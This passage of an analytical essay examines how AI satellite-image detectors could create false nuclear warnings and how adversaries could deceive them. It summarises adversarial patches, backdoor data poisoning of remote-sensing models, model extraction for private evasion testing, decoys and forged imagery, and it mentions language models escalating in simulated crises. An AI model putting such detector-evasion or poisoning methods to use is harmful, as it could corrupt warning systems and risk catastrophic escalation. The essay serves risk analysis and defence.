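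Johnson's argument about intent matters most for a launcher report. In June 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but designed the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, whereas a program might have classified the attack as simple aggression. Once a display labels an adversary's intent as hostile, an official who thinks the launchers are moving for an exercise has to dispute a label that looks like a measurement.

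The evidence on both sides is thin. Holmes and Wheeler rely on theory and on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the same two crises and concludes, much more pessimistically, that a system trained on the doctrines of the time might have decided to launch nuclear weapons. The conclusions differ partly because Brookings imagines a machine that makes the decision rather than one that only advises, as Holmes and Wheeler do. They also depend on what each author assumes the machine has learned.

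Johnson uses fictional scenarios, which he wrote with the help of language models. In one, an American system puts the chance of a Chinese missile strike at 82 per cent, and the United States disperses aircraft. A Chinese system then reports a 91 per cent chance of an American attack, China moves its missiles, and the American figure rises to 95 per cent. The scenario clearly illustrates how such an escalation could happen, but it can't show how likely it is. Johnson accepts that such systems could support restraint under the right conditions.

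Johnson also cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. He treats the delay as a possible danger, since commanders need to act quickly. He would be right with missiles in flight, but A's leaders would have benefited from this kind of delay. Similarly, participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) worried less about AI outputs that people had time to check than about those meant to support a rapid decision that nobody could verify.

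King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes 21 simulated crises in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 per cent of them, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. This gives some support to Johnson's concern that such systems lean towards escalation. But the models were playing the leaders, so the games don't show how a human leader would respond to their advice. Johnson argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that leaders who think flexibly will treat the same machine advice very differently from those attached to a single doctrine.

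A more direct test would give teams of experienced officials the same false launcher report, some with an AI adviser and some without, and record which explanations they considered and what they ordered. Neither Holmes and Wheeler's brief nor Johnson's article reports such an experiment.

Even a good adviser on motives would start from the assessment it received. If A's leaders had asked such an adviser why B was dispersing its missiles, it might have suggested that B was afraid. That could have persuaded them to use the hotline first, and the call might have exposed the mistake. But the adviser would still have assumed that the dispersal was real, even though the untouched snow outside the garages showed that no launcher had moved.

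## How the adversary responds to alerts and to the fear of being found

In the invented crisis between A and B, A's bombers took off because a detector had mistaken timber trucks for missile launchers. B's leaders don't know about the mistake. They see only that A has begun to scatter its bombers on the fourth day of a border crisis, and they have to guess why. If they guess that A is preparing to attack, they may move their own launchers out of the garages for safety, which would make the detector's false report true.

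A's software can also affect B long before any crisis. If B's leaders believe that the software can find their launchers, they may build more missiles, keep them readier to fire or plan to disperse them earlier. They may do so even if the software is poor, because they cannot test it. Even its owners can misjudge its accuracy. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 per cent.

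### How a false report can come true

Suppose B's launchers leave that evening. The next morning A's satellite takes clear pictures of ten of them on the forest roads, and this time the detector identifies them correctly. Officials who missed the correction about the timber trucks will remember the warning that B had begun to disperse, see the pictures, and conclude that the warning was accurate.

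A's analysts should learn very little from the new pictures. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent beforehand, and think B would disperse its launchers before 90 per cent of attacks and on 2 per cent of ordinary days. With those figures, the pictures would have a likelihood ratio of 45 and would raise the chance of an attack to about 31 per cent. But the 2 per cent figure doesn't apply here, because B had just watched A scatter its bombers. If B would respond to that by dispersing 80 per cent of the time, even with no plan to attack, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and the chance of an attack stays close to 1 per cent.

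Both calculations use the same image. To get the second answer, an analyst has to know what A's air force did the day before, and a program that monitors only B's bases doesn't record that.

Nobody can say from experience how likely such a response is. FPRI, the think tank that studied the hunt for mobile missiles, wrote in 2020 that no country had ever dispersed its whole mobile force. It expects that a full dispersal would shock other governments, set off "ripple alerts" outside the region and perhaps provoke a pre-emptive attack. It adds that a state may disperse some of its missiles to show resolve, so B's response to a false alarm could include a real threat.

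Warhead movements might offer a clue to B's intentions. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them separately from their launchers. If so, a Chinese attack would require convoys from the warhead depots, which FPRI thinks modern sensors are increasingly likely to detect. But a government that feared an attack would probably send the same convoys, since a launcher without a warhead can't retaliate.

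A may also decide to strike first rather than wait. Fetter and Sankaran argue that a country can be tempted to do this even without tracking launchers continuously. If it detects that an adversary is about to move its forces, it may see a brief chance to destroy them before they leave. On this reasoning, a false report that launchers are starting to leave is more dangerous than a false report that they have already gone, because A's leaders would have reason to believe they had only hours left to attack.

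### A simple feedback model

Suppose that a single number can express how ready each side's forces are. A false finding leads A to raise its readiness by s. B sees this and raises its own by a fraction b of A's rise, which is bs. A responds with a fraction a of B's rise, which adds ab × s to A's readiness, and so on. A's total rise is

s + (ab)s + (ab)²s + (ab)³s + … = s / (1 − ab),

as long as ab is below 1. B's total rise is b times as large.

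| a | b | A's total rise | B's total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33s | 0.67s |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3s | 4.7s |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.37s | 1.23s |
| 1 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

If each side responds to the other's moves at 50 percent of their size, the false signal grows by a third and the process soon dies out. At 90 percent the signal grows more than fivefold, and at 95 percent about tenfold. A small increase in nervousness therefore has a much larger effect when both governments are already nervous.

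The total stays low if either side responds weakly. In the third row, B responds as strongly as in the second, but A responds weakly, and the total is barely higher than for two moderate states. When Lieutenant General Perroots left Western alert levels unchanged in November 1983, he in effect set his side's fraction to zero.

Readiness also settles sooner when both sides respond calmly. With both fractions at 0.5, A's readiness gets 94 per cent of the way to its final level after one exchange (one response by B and one by A). With both at 0.9, it takes ten exchanges to get 90 per cent of the way. If an exchange takes a day, because each side needs new images, a meeting and time to carry out its orders, the dangerous case builds up over more than a week. Somebody could find the original mistake in that time, but by then most of the rise in readiness would have a real cause.

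The model leaves out a great deal. Alert levels come in steps, so a government might ignore several small changes and then respond to the next with a large one. Forces also have a maximum readiness, so no real alert can grow without limit. The two fractions are also unlikely to stay constant. A's leaders will probably respond more strongly once B's real dispersal seems to confirm the first report, and less strongly if they learn about the timber trucks.

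The model also assumes that each side sees everything the other does, that no third country joins in, and that readiness can fall as easily as it rises. In practice, a government may want the other side to stand down first. The most serious omission is war, since the model has no point at which a leader decides to strike. Nobody has measured a or b for any pair of nuclear-armed states, so the numbers only show how the outcome depends on a and b.

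### What Chinese researchers fear from American AI

The fear of being found is best documented in China. Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to a *New York Times* review published on 23 November 2026 and summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). For the review, Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former US officials. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough missiles would survive an attack to hit back.

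Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing predicted that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". If missiles were already flying towards the United States, their flight time would set the deadline, so a president who had the analysis after 90 seconds would have more time left to question it. The prediction is more alarming if the United States attacks first, because a Chinese launcher would have less time to drive away after American software found it. Even then, a long-range missile would take another 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, by Fetter and Sankaran's figures.

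The underlying argument dates back to at least 2018. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises a report from that year by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who argued that AI can upset the balance between nuclear powers just by making retaliation less credible, even if it cannot destroy a whole arsenal. In their account, American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased this worry in both China and Russia. If an attack seems less risky and more likely to succeed, leaders face more pressure to strike first. They may instead build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence, and the resulting race may push them into using unsafe AI systems.

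Chen and Zhu suggest that a defender could attack the other side's sensors, fool its software or deceive it about where the missiles are. They concede that such measures could cause misjudgement and accidental escalation. A country that disabled a reconnaissance satellite to protect its launchers, for example, would give its adversary good reason to raise its own alert level. Chen and Zhu end with a dilemma in which a state must either launch too early or lose the war.

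Other parts of the Chinese literature are more hopeful. The same 2018 report says that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they don't trust each other, and that states can restore deterrence by other means, such as stronger silos. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

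The hundred studies are also not all independent evidence. Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw on Western writings about AI and nuclear weapons, so many of the studies may repeat the same few American claims. An American analyst who then cited Chinese alarm as proof that the technology works would be counting those claims twice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* gives another reason for caution. It re-examined the Chinese sources behind a New York Times report that had suggested a major shift in Chinese nuclear doctrine, and found little evidence of one in them.

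Still, fear is easier to establish than a change of doctrine, and people outside the military describe it too. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the *New York Times* that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing. American conduct gives some grounds for concern. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts CNN's reporting that US forces prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report an analyst had generated with a language model.

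### Whether mobile missiles can still hide

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, as better remote sensing has done for hiding. They say this has made nuclear forces around the world considerably more vulnerable to counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before it can use them. *AI and ISR*, an essay on an internet forum, extends the argument to machine learning, which is unusually good at detecting faint signals in noise.

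To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to see it, recognise it and hit it before it moves. Fetter, of the University of Maryland, and Sankaran, of the University of Texas, find large obstacles at each step.

By one estimate, night and cloud limit satellites with ordinary cameras to observing a place on land during about 30 per cent of all hours. Watching several places at once is much harder. Using hourly weather data for 2021, the same study found that satellite cameras could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases all at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

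Radar works at night and through cloud, but constant coverage takes many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. The most capable constellation in the study had 21 radar satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Covering the area 75 per cent of the time would have required 88 satellites at that resolution, or 300 at ten centimetres. At about $1 billion for each extra satellite, constellations that large were too expensive for anyone to buy.

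Small radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage of the Earth. But each can image only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large radars in the 2007 study could, so an agency would get at best about twice as much area for the same money. The main advantage is that the agency could have more satellites, with shorter gaps between visits to places it already suspects.

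Radar that detects movement picks up fast vehicles best, so a launcher can avoid detection by slowing down or stopping. Mountains can also block a radar satellite's slanting view of a valley.

Recognizing launchers is even harder. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if software wrongly identified only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles as launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is reasonable for a whole country but too high for a search near known missile bases. An attacker that could rule out 99 per cent of the vehicles by location would face one false target for each real one, and would still waste half its weapons.

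The defender can also make recognition harder on purpose. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. A country may keep its best tricks for wartime, so an attacker can't learn from peacetime tests how well its own software would work against them.

Finally, the launcher may move while the missile is in the air. American nuclear missiles cannot receive new targets after launch, partly because an adversary might interfere with the transmission, so the attacker would have to cover every place the launcher could have reached. According to Fetter and Sankaran, this takes several to a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads. If it kept half in reserve against Russia, the remaining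 900 would cover 75 launchers at 12 warheads each, but only 25 at 36 each.

A much earlier Chinese study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007), reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It examined whether a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31, a road-mobile long-range missile. Li doubted that the radar could do so if the Chinese military took fairly simple countermeasures, but he concluded that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal.

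Newer modelling is more worrying for China. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. It finds very few of China's mobile missiles would survive an American nuclear attack that caught them in their peacetime garrisons. If the force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total. The calculation assumes that American surveillance continues to improve.

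Much of the gap between this result and the barrage figures comes from what the launchers do after leaving their garages. In Wu's model, they drive to underground sites, whereas Fetter and Sankaran's largest figures are for launchers that are free to roam. Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, but they may also turn moving targets into fixed ones, whose locations an attacker can look for in advance.

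Evidence from recent wars is mixed. Aircrews failed to find Iraq's launchers in 1991, but CSIS cites an argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that a nuclear power would prepare far better for such a hunt. Israel did prepare before its 2025 campaign against Iran, spending years on intelligence work and smuggling attack drones into the country. Israel says it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and Iran's later salvoes were much smaller than its first. That is impressive for a conventional war, but about 240 launchers were left, and if they had carried nuclear missiles, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel. Its success also owed a lot to spies, so it is weak evidence of what software can do with satellite images.

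The two sides of the dispute partly answer different questions. Both countries can be uneasy about the same numbers, because an attacker needs to be almost sure of destroying everything, while a defender needs to be almost sure that enough will survive. Neither Fetter and Sankaran nor CSIS thinks that the United States could count on destroying everything in an attack on China, but China can't count on enough surviving either. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons, each nearly thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would devastate American cities, but CSIS points out that advocates of missile defence hope future systems could intercept that many.

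The model also links the fear of being found to the danger of false alarms. If China's launchers are far safer on high alert than in their garages, its leaders have a strong reason to disperse them early in a crisis. American analysts would then see real launchers on the road while China was planning no attack, and would have to decide what the movement meant. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale makes the related point that tracking matters only once the defender is on alert, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime.

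### China's silos, launch pads and early warning

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate is slightly lower. China has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. Zhang argues that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it is concerned about whether its forces could survive American counterforce weapons and missile defences.

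AI was probably not the original cause of China's nuclear buildup. According to Zhang, China set the scale of its new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, before the Pentagon created Project Maven. FPRI suggested in 2020 that an American forecast of a doubling of China's forces might reflect Beijing's understanding of how well AI-directed searches work. Zhang's dates count against that explanation for the initial decision, but AI may well have strengthened the case for continuing.

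Silos are also an odd response to a fear of being found, since researchers outside government located these on commercial satellite images. CSIS calculates that none would currently survive an accurate American nuclear attack, and that no more than two or three missiles would survive in 2035 even if China had loaded every silo. But attacking silos takes many warheads. If American planners aimed two at each of 320 silos, they would need 640. They would also have to target silos that may be empty, since US intelligence believes China has loaded only about a third of those at its new bases (Liang 2026).

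Newer construction may help the mobile launchers directly. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, describe more than 80 pads that mobile launchers and air-defence batteries could use, along with bunkers and communications sites. Some of the scholars they consulted think the complex is meant to ensure that no American first strike could reliably stop China from retaliating. This fits a general fear of American attack, but the images can't show how much of that fear is about AI.

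Of these changes, early warning matters most for false alarms. The US Defense Department says China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. China's November 2025 arms control white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is developing, and repeats its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit and thinks the silos will add little to China's ability to retaliate unless the warning system improves.

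Once a country plans to launch on warning, a sensor fault like the Soviet one of 1983 becomes much more dangerous. Even an exaggerated fear that American software can find its launchers could therefore lead China to rely on a system that leaves far less time to catch mistakes.

FPRI sees a precedent in the 1980s, when more accurate missiles, several warheads on each missile, anti-submarine weapons and plans for missile defence appeared to give the United States, at least in theory, the ability to strike first. The United States never used that ability, but FPRI blames it for paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow. FPRI expects smaller nuclear powers to react similarly to better tracking, most likely by adding missiles.

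### MizarVision and the spread of satellite detection

A and B both have reconnaissance satellites, but in a real crisis private companies would be watching as well. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can photograph a place six times a day on average, with half-metre pixels, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day, with sharper images. Each SkySat cost less than $5 million to build. The French SPOT satellites of the 1980s and 1990s cost about $200 million each and had ten-metre pixels.

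Someone still has to find the military forces in an image, which used to be a job for a handful of intelligence agencies. The Chinese company MizarVision did this for US forces in the Middle East and made its AI-labelled pictures public.

Aircraft on open tarmac are relatively easy to spot, and they include bombers that have moved to another airfield, so a company like this could report the kind of alert that A ordered. B's leaders might learn of it from the news, at the same time as their own public and every neighbouring government. They would then find it harder to respond quietly or not at all, which means a higher b in the model.

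Publication can also start the process. If a company publishes an image that labels a row of tanker aircraft as bombers, it makes the same kind of mistake as A's detector, but no imagery analyst or intelligence agency has to approve the image before a foreign government sees it.

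## How an adversary or third party can deceive the software

In the invented crisis, A's detector mistook timber trucks for missile launchers by accident, but someone could also cause such a mistake deliberately. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military already trains for this in conventional warfare. Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp its computers with noise. The aim is to make the enemy's AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat".

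For nuclear alerts, phantom launchers are a more immediate problem than hidden ones. If someone creates the appearance of ten launchers on the road, A's leaders may get a warning that B is dispersing its missiles. If B hides ten launchers, A's agency receives ten fewer reports that could prompt an alert. Hiding is still dangerous, because A might miss a real attack or wrongly believe that it could destroy B's whole force.

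### Who might want a false warning

B may use dummy launchers simply to protect its real ones. If it sends out ten real launchers and thirty dummies, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to aim at all forty. But A's software may count forty launchers leaving their bases, so B could alarm A without meaning to. B might also send out dummies repeatedly until A's analysts stop believing the reports, and then move its real missiles. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, notes that decoys can make an adversary doubt its own intelligence, which leads to hesitation and miscalculation.

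A third country, C, could have a stronger motive to cause a false alarm. If C is at war with B, it may want A to threaten B or join in. A rival of both might want them occupied with each other. Strategists call a war that an outsider provokes between two other states a catalytic war. C would have trouble parking dummy launchers outside B's garrisons, but it could publish a fabricated image or tamper with data that A buys.

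Deliberate errors are worse than accidental ones because the deceiver chooses where they appear. A detector's accidental false detections are spread over a whole country, and most are nowhere near a missile base. In the monitoring example, two launchers were usually out and six set off the alarm, so a deceiver could set it off by placing four dummies near one garrison.

Even a small chance of deception limits how much a sighting can prove. In the earlier calculation, B dispersed its launchers before 90 per cent of attacks and on 2 per cent of ordinary days, so a sighting had a likelihood ratio of 45 and raised the chance of an attack from 1 to 31 per cent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance, when no attack is coming, that somebody is faking a dispersal well enough to pass. Then

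LR = 0.9 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 13,

and the chance of an attack rises only to about 12 per cent. Even if B never dispersed on ordinary days, the ratio could not exceed 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. A more accurate detector would not raise that limit unless it could also recognise the fakes.

### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy looks like the real thing, so it can fool a person as well as a program. Decoys and ordinary vehicles misled aircrews over Iraq in 1991, long before anyone used neural networks to identify targets. Brady Africk reported in June 2024 that Russia had added decoys to air bases near Ukraine.

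Companies now sell decoys and camouflage designed to fool several types of sensor at once. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese firms that offer inflatable, full-size decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, radar reflectors, devices that imitate a vehicle's signature, and camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras. The firms' sales claims don't show how well the products would fool someone who studied them closely. A convincing dummy of a 20-metre missile launcher would also need support vehicles and tracks in the mud.

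Camouflage mainly hides things, but it also makes decoys more believable. If A knows that B covers its launchers with nets, a partly covered dummy may look more authentic than one in the open, and the net hides the dummy's flaws.

### Jingjie He's analysis and patterns that mislead a detector

In *The emerging AI battlespace* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026), Jingjie He describes arms control monitoring as a contest between hiders and seekers, and sorts attacks on software that analyses satellite images into four types. Data poisoning corrupts the examples that a model learns from. Model evasion alters the inputs to a trained model. Data inference extracts information about the training data, and model extraction copies a model by sending it many inputs and recording its outputs. Inference and extraction don't deceive anyone directly, but a copied model would let an attacker test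 an evasion in private.

Evasion is possible because a detector responds to patterns in the pixels, including some that mean nothing to a person. Someone with a copy of the detector can use a computer to search for a pattern that lowers the detector's score for a vehicle. *The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage*, published by IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, quotes a 2017 finding that making the same very small change to ordinary photographs can cause a leading program to mislabel most of them.

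*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), one of the studies Jingjie He cites, tested patterns for hiding aircraft and other large military equipment from drones. A patch covering a small part of an object could stop a detector from finding the object at all. But the researchers added the patches to the images by computer and never printed them.

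Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, whom she also cites, did use real objects. They printed patterns on paper, fixed them to the roofs of three cars or laid them on the ground around the cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone 60 metres up. The detector's average score fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. (The paper's text gives 85 per cent as the upper figure, but the largest fall in its table of results is 80.)

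A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. One car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29, which would remove it from the results at a threshold of 0.5. A fall of 25 per cent would have left it just under 0.7, and the car would still have been detected. The effect was also unreliable. In sunlight, a roof pattern cut the white car's score by about 71 per cent in the street but by only 25 per cent in the car park. Patterns on the ground worked better than roof patterns in the computer tests but worse outdoors.

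Some of the effect may have come from covering part of the car. In the computer tests for the street, sheets of random colours on the roof lowered scores by 29 per cent, while the designed pattern lowered them by 71 per cent. The outdoor tests compared the designed patterns only with uncovered cars, so they can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the car.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the computer tests. On a measure that averages precision over recall, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on unaltered images, 20 with random roof patterns and 6 with designed ones. Random patterns alone therefore produced most of the drop, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the designed patterns. Their outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, so both papers rely on the same outdoor experiment.

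A launcher seen from orbit is a very different target from these cars. Du and colleagues' roof sheet was about 1.2 metres by 0.8, which would cover about 11 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. A sheet over a whole launcher would cover several hundred, but the design would still have to work through haze and dust and from a slanted angle. Du and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. That assumption is realistic for a detector built from public software, but less so for a classified one that outsiders can't query.

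All these experiments tried to hide vehicles. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2024 study, also tried to hide them from overhead detectors, under realistic limits, and RAND focused on hiding vehicles when it studied whether such attacks are feasible in military operations. Jingjie He says only that the technique could "theoretically" create decoys and overwhelm a monitoring system with false alarms, particularly one that tracks moving objects. Ground-level research reviewed by Du and colleagues gives this some support, since patterns made programs assign a label the attacker chose. But a sheet that a detector reports as a launcher would still look like a sheet to an analyst, whereas an inflatable launcher might fool both the detector and the analyst.

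### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also interfere before the detector exists, by adding false or altered examples to the images it learns from. This is called data poisoning. A common form, the backdoor, trains the model to behave normally until a chosen signal, called a trigger, appears in an image. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022; cited by Jingjie He) blended an invisible trigger into satellite and aerial images. The attack worked on four public image collections, against both programs that label whole scenes and programs that label each pixel. The trigger was added digitally and is hard to reproduce on the ground, so an attacker would probably need access to the images themselves. *OOBA* (2026) describes an attack more relevant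 to searching for launchers. Its backdoor makes an object detector draw boxes in the wrong place or mislabel objects, so the detector could in principle label a truck as a launcher.

The Israeli security research institute INSS (2026) argues that poisoning is a strategic weakness because governments rely on data and models they don't fully control. The person who uses the results may never see the material that corrupted them. An attacker would most likely poison a launcher detector through the public part of its training. Agencies presumably guard their own pictures of launchers, but transfer learning often starts from a network trained on public images.

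B could corrupt even A's secret training data without access to A's computers. If B leaves convincing dummy launchers outside a garrison for years and A's analysts label them as real, A's next detector will learn to identify the dummies as launchers.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, treats poisoning an adversary's military AI as a possible advantage for the United States. Poisoning is riskier against nuclear warning systems than on a battlefield. If state A corrupts state B's warning software so that it misses A's bombers, the software may also behave unpredictably in a crisis and could falsely warn B that A is attacking.

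### Fabricated and altered satellite images

A forger can generate a whole satellite image, paste in an object from another image, copy an object within the same image, or have a program paint a new object into a chosen area. In *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, Glaser (2023) found few known cases of anyone using AI to alter satellite images maliciously, though he thought circumstantial evidence pointed to some.

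Researchers have had little good material for testing whether software can spot such forgeries. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) write that many fakes in earlier collections could be recognised by blur, warped shapes or even website logos. In August 2026 the team, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, released 30 altered images and 30 genuine ones. Ten of the altered images contain a random square from another picture, ten contain an object that a person cut out and placed sensibly, and ten contain something painted in by a generative model, such as an aeroplane or a building. Each altered image comes with a map of the changed pixels. The team did not test any detector on the images, so the work does not show how well existing software would spot the changes.

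The laboratory's larger study followed in November. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, collected 18,410 images and trained five programs to tell genuine images from wholly generated ones. The table shows the share of images each program classified correctly.

| Program | Familiar generators and image sources | New generators | New generators and new sources of genuine images |
|---|---|---|---|
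| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

A forger would choose a generator that the defender hasn't seen, so the last two columns matter most. Detectors also mistake genuine images for fakes. Co-Spy labelled 46 per cent of genuine images from new sources as fake, and such an error could lead an agency to dismiss a real warning from a newly launched satellite.

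DINOv3-sup was the most accurate in the last column, where it detected 72 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the genuine images. If one image in 10,000 is fake, then in every 10,000 images it would wrongly flag about 700 genuine ones and have a 72 per cent chance of detecting the fake, so only about one in 1,000 flagged images would be fake. If the software flagged a genuine picture of B's launchers, B could cite the flag to claim that the picture was fabricated.

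To detect small alterations, the team trained another program to mark the altered pixels. It reached an F1 score of about 0.80 on familiar kinds of alteration. Objects copied within the same picture were among the hardest to find, and a forger might use this method to make one parked launcher look like three.

### What each defence stops

An agency that owns its satellites and checks their findings in several ways is much harder to deceive than a researcher's test program, though each of these defences has weaknesses. The deceiver may have to fool a camera, a radar and an analyst, and then do it again on the satellite's next pass.

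| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of sensor | Printed patterns and simple dummies that look right only to a camera | Decoys with radar reflectors and heat sources |
| Direct control of satellites and data links | Images forged by outsiders, and changes to pixels on the way to the detector | Anything on the ground, corrupted training data, and insiders |
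| Repeated passes | A single forged image, patterns that depend on angle or light, and dummies that never move | Good decoys that someone moves between passes |
| Human inspection | Patterns and backdoors that put a launcher label on something else | Good decoys, good forgeries, and launchers the detector never marked |
| Checks on training data and models | Many poisoned examples and some backdoors | Decoys, forged images, and dummies that analysts labelled as launchers |
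| Software that spots forgeries | Many fakes from familiar generators | New generators, and genuine photographs of decoys |

Human inspection is a much better defence against phantom launchers than against hidden ones. An analyst can check a launcher that the software falsely detects, but has nothing to check when a pattern hides a real one from the software, unless somebody searches the image independently.

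Direct control helps governments that have their own satellites, but not those that depend on commercial images or on an ally. Glaser points out that marking computer-generated images does little about misinformation, and would ideally have all authentic images marked instead. A satellite operator could digitally sign each image so that a buyer could tell if anyone had altered it later. The signature would not expose a physical decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, because the photograph of it would be authentic.

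Jingjie He recommends mostly organisational defences: strict control of data and models, more robust software, better monitoring, shared knowledge of threats, and plans that can adapt when an attack succeeds. These are sensible against poisoning and model theft, but they do less against a well-made dummy in a forest.

Decoys seem the most practical way to create a false nuclear warning from inside B's territory, because they survive the most checks and need no knowledge of A's software. An outsider could more easily forge an image, but the forgery should fail as soon as A photographs the place itself. If a deception had an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving each new look, it would have only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten, so keeping it up for a week would be difficult. In the invented crisis, however, A's leaders ordered their bombers to disperse before the second satellite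 pass, so a deceiver would have had to fool only the first.

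## What stops a wrong finding, and how the same tools can calm a crisis

In the invented crisis, A's leaders dispersed their bombers because of one photograph. If they had needed a matching radar image first, the bombers would have stayed on the ground until a radar satellite came over. The rule would also have delayed the bombers if B had really been preparing to attack. Most safeguards involve a similar trade-off, in lost time or missed warnings.

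### Requiring two sensors to agree

Suppose a camera satellite and a radar satellite each detect 90 per cent of real dispersals and each give a false alarm on 2 per cent of ordinary days. If their errors are independent, the chance that both detect a real dispersal is

0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent,

and the chance that both give a false alarm on the same ordinary day is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent.

An agency that waited for both would cut its false alarms from about seven a year to one in about seven years, but it would miss 19 per cent of real dispersals instead of 10. The table compares other rules for sensors of the same quality.

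| Rule for raising an alarm | Real dispersals caught | Ordinary days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 0.04% |
| Either of two sensors | 99% | 4% |
| Any two of three sensors | 97% | 0.12% |

An alarm from either satellite is enough to justify ordering another image, which costs little, but a change of alert level could require alarms from both. Requiring alarms from any two of three independent sensors would be better still, because it would produce fewer false alarms than relying on one sensor and also miss fewer real events.

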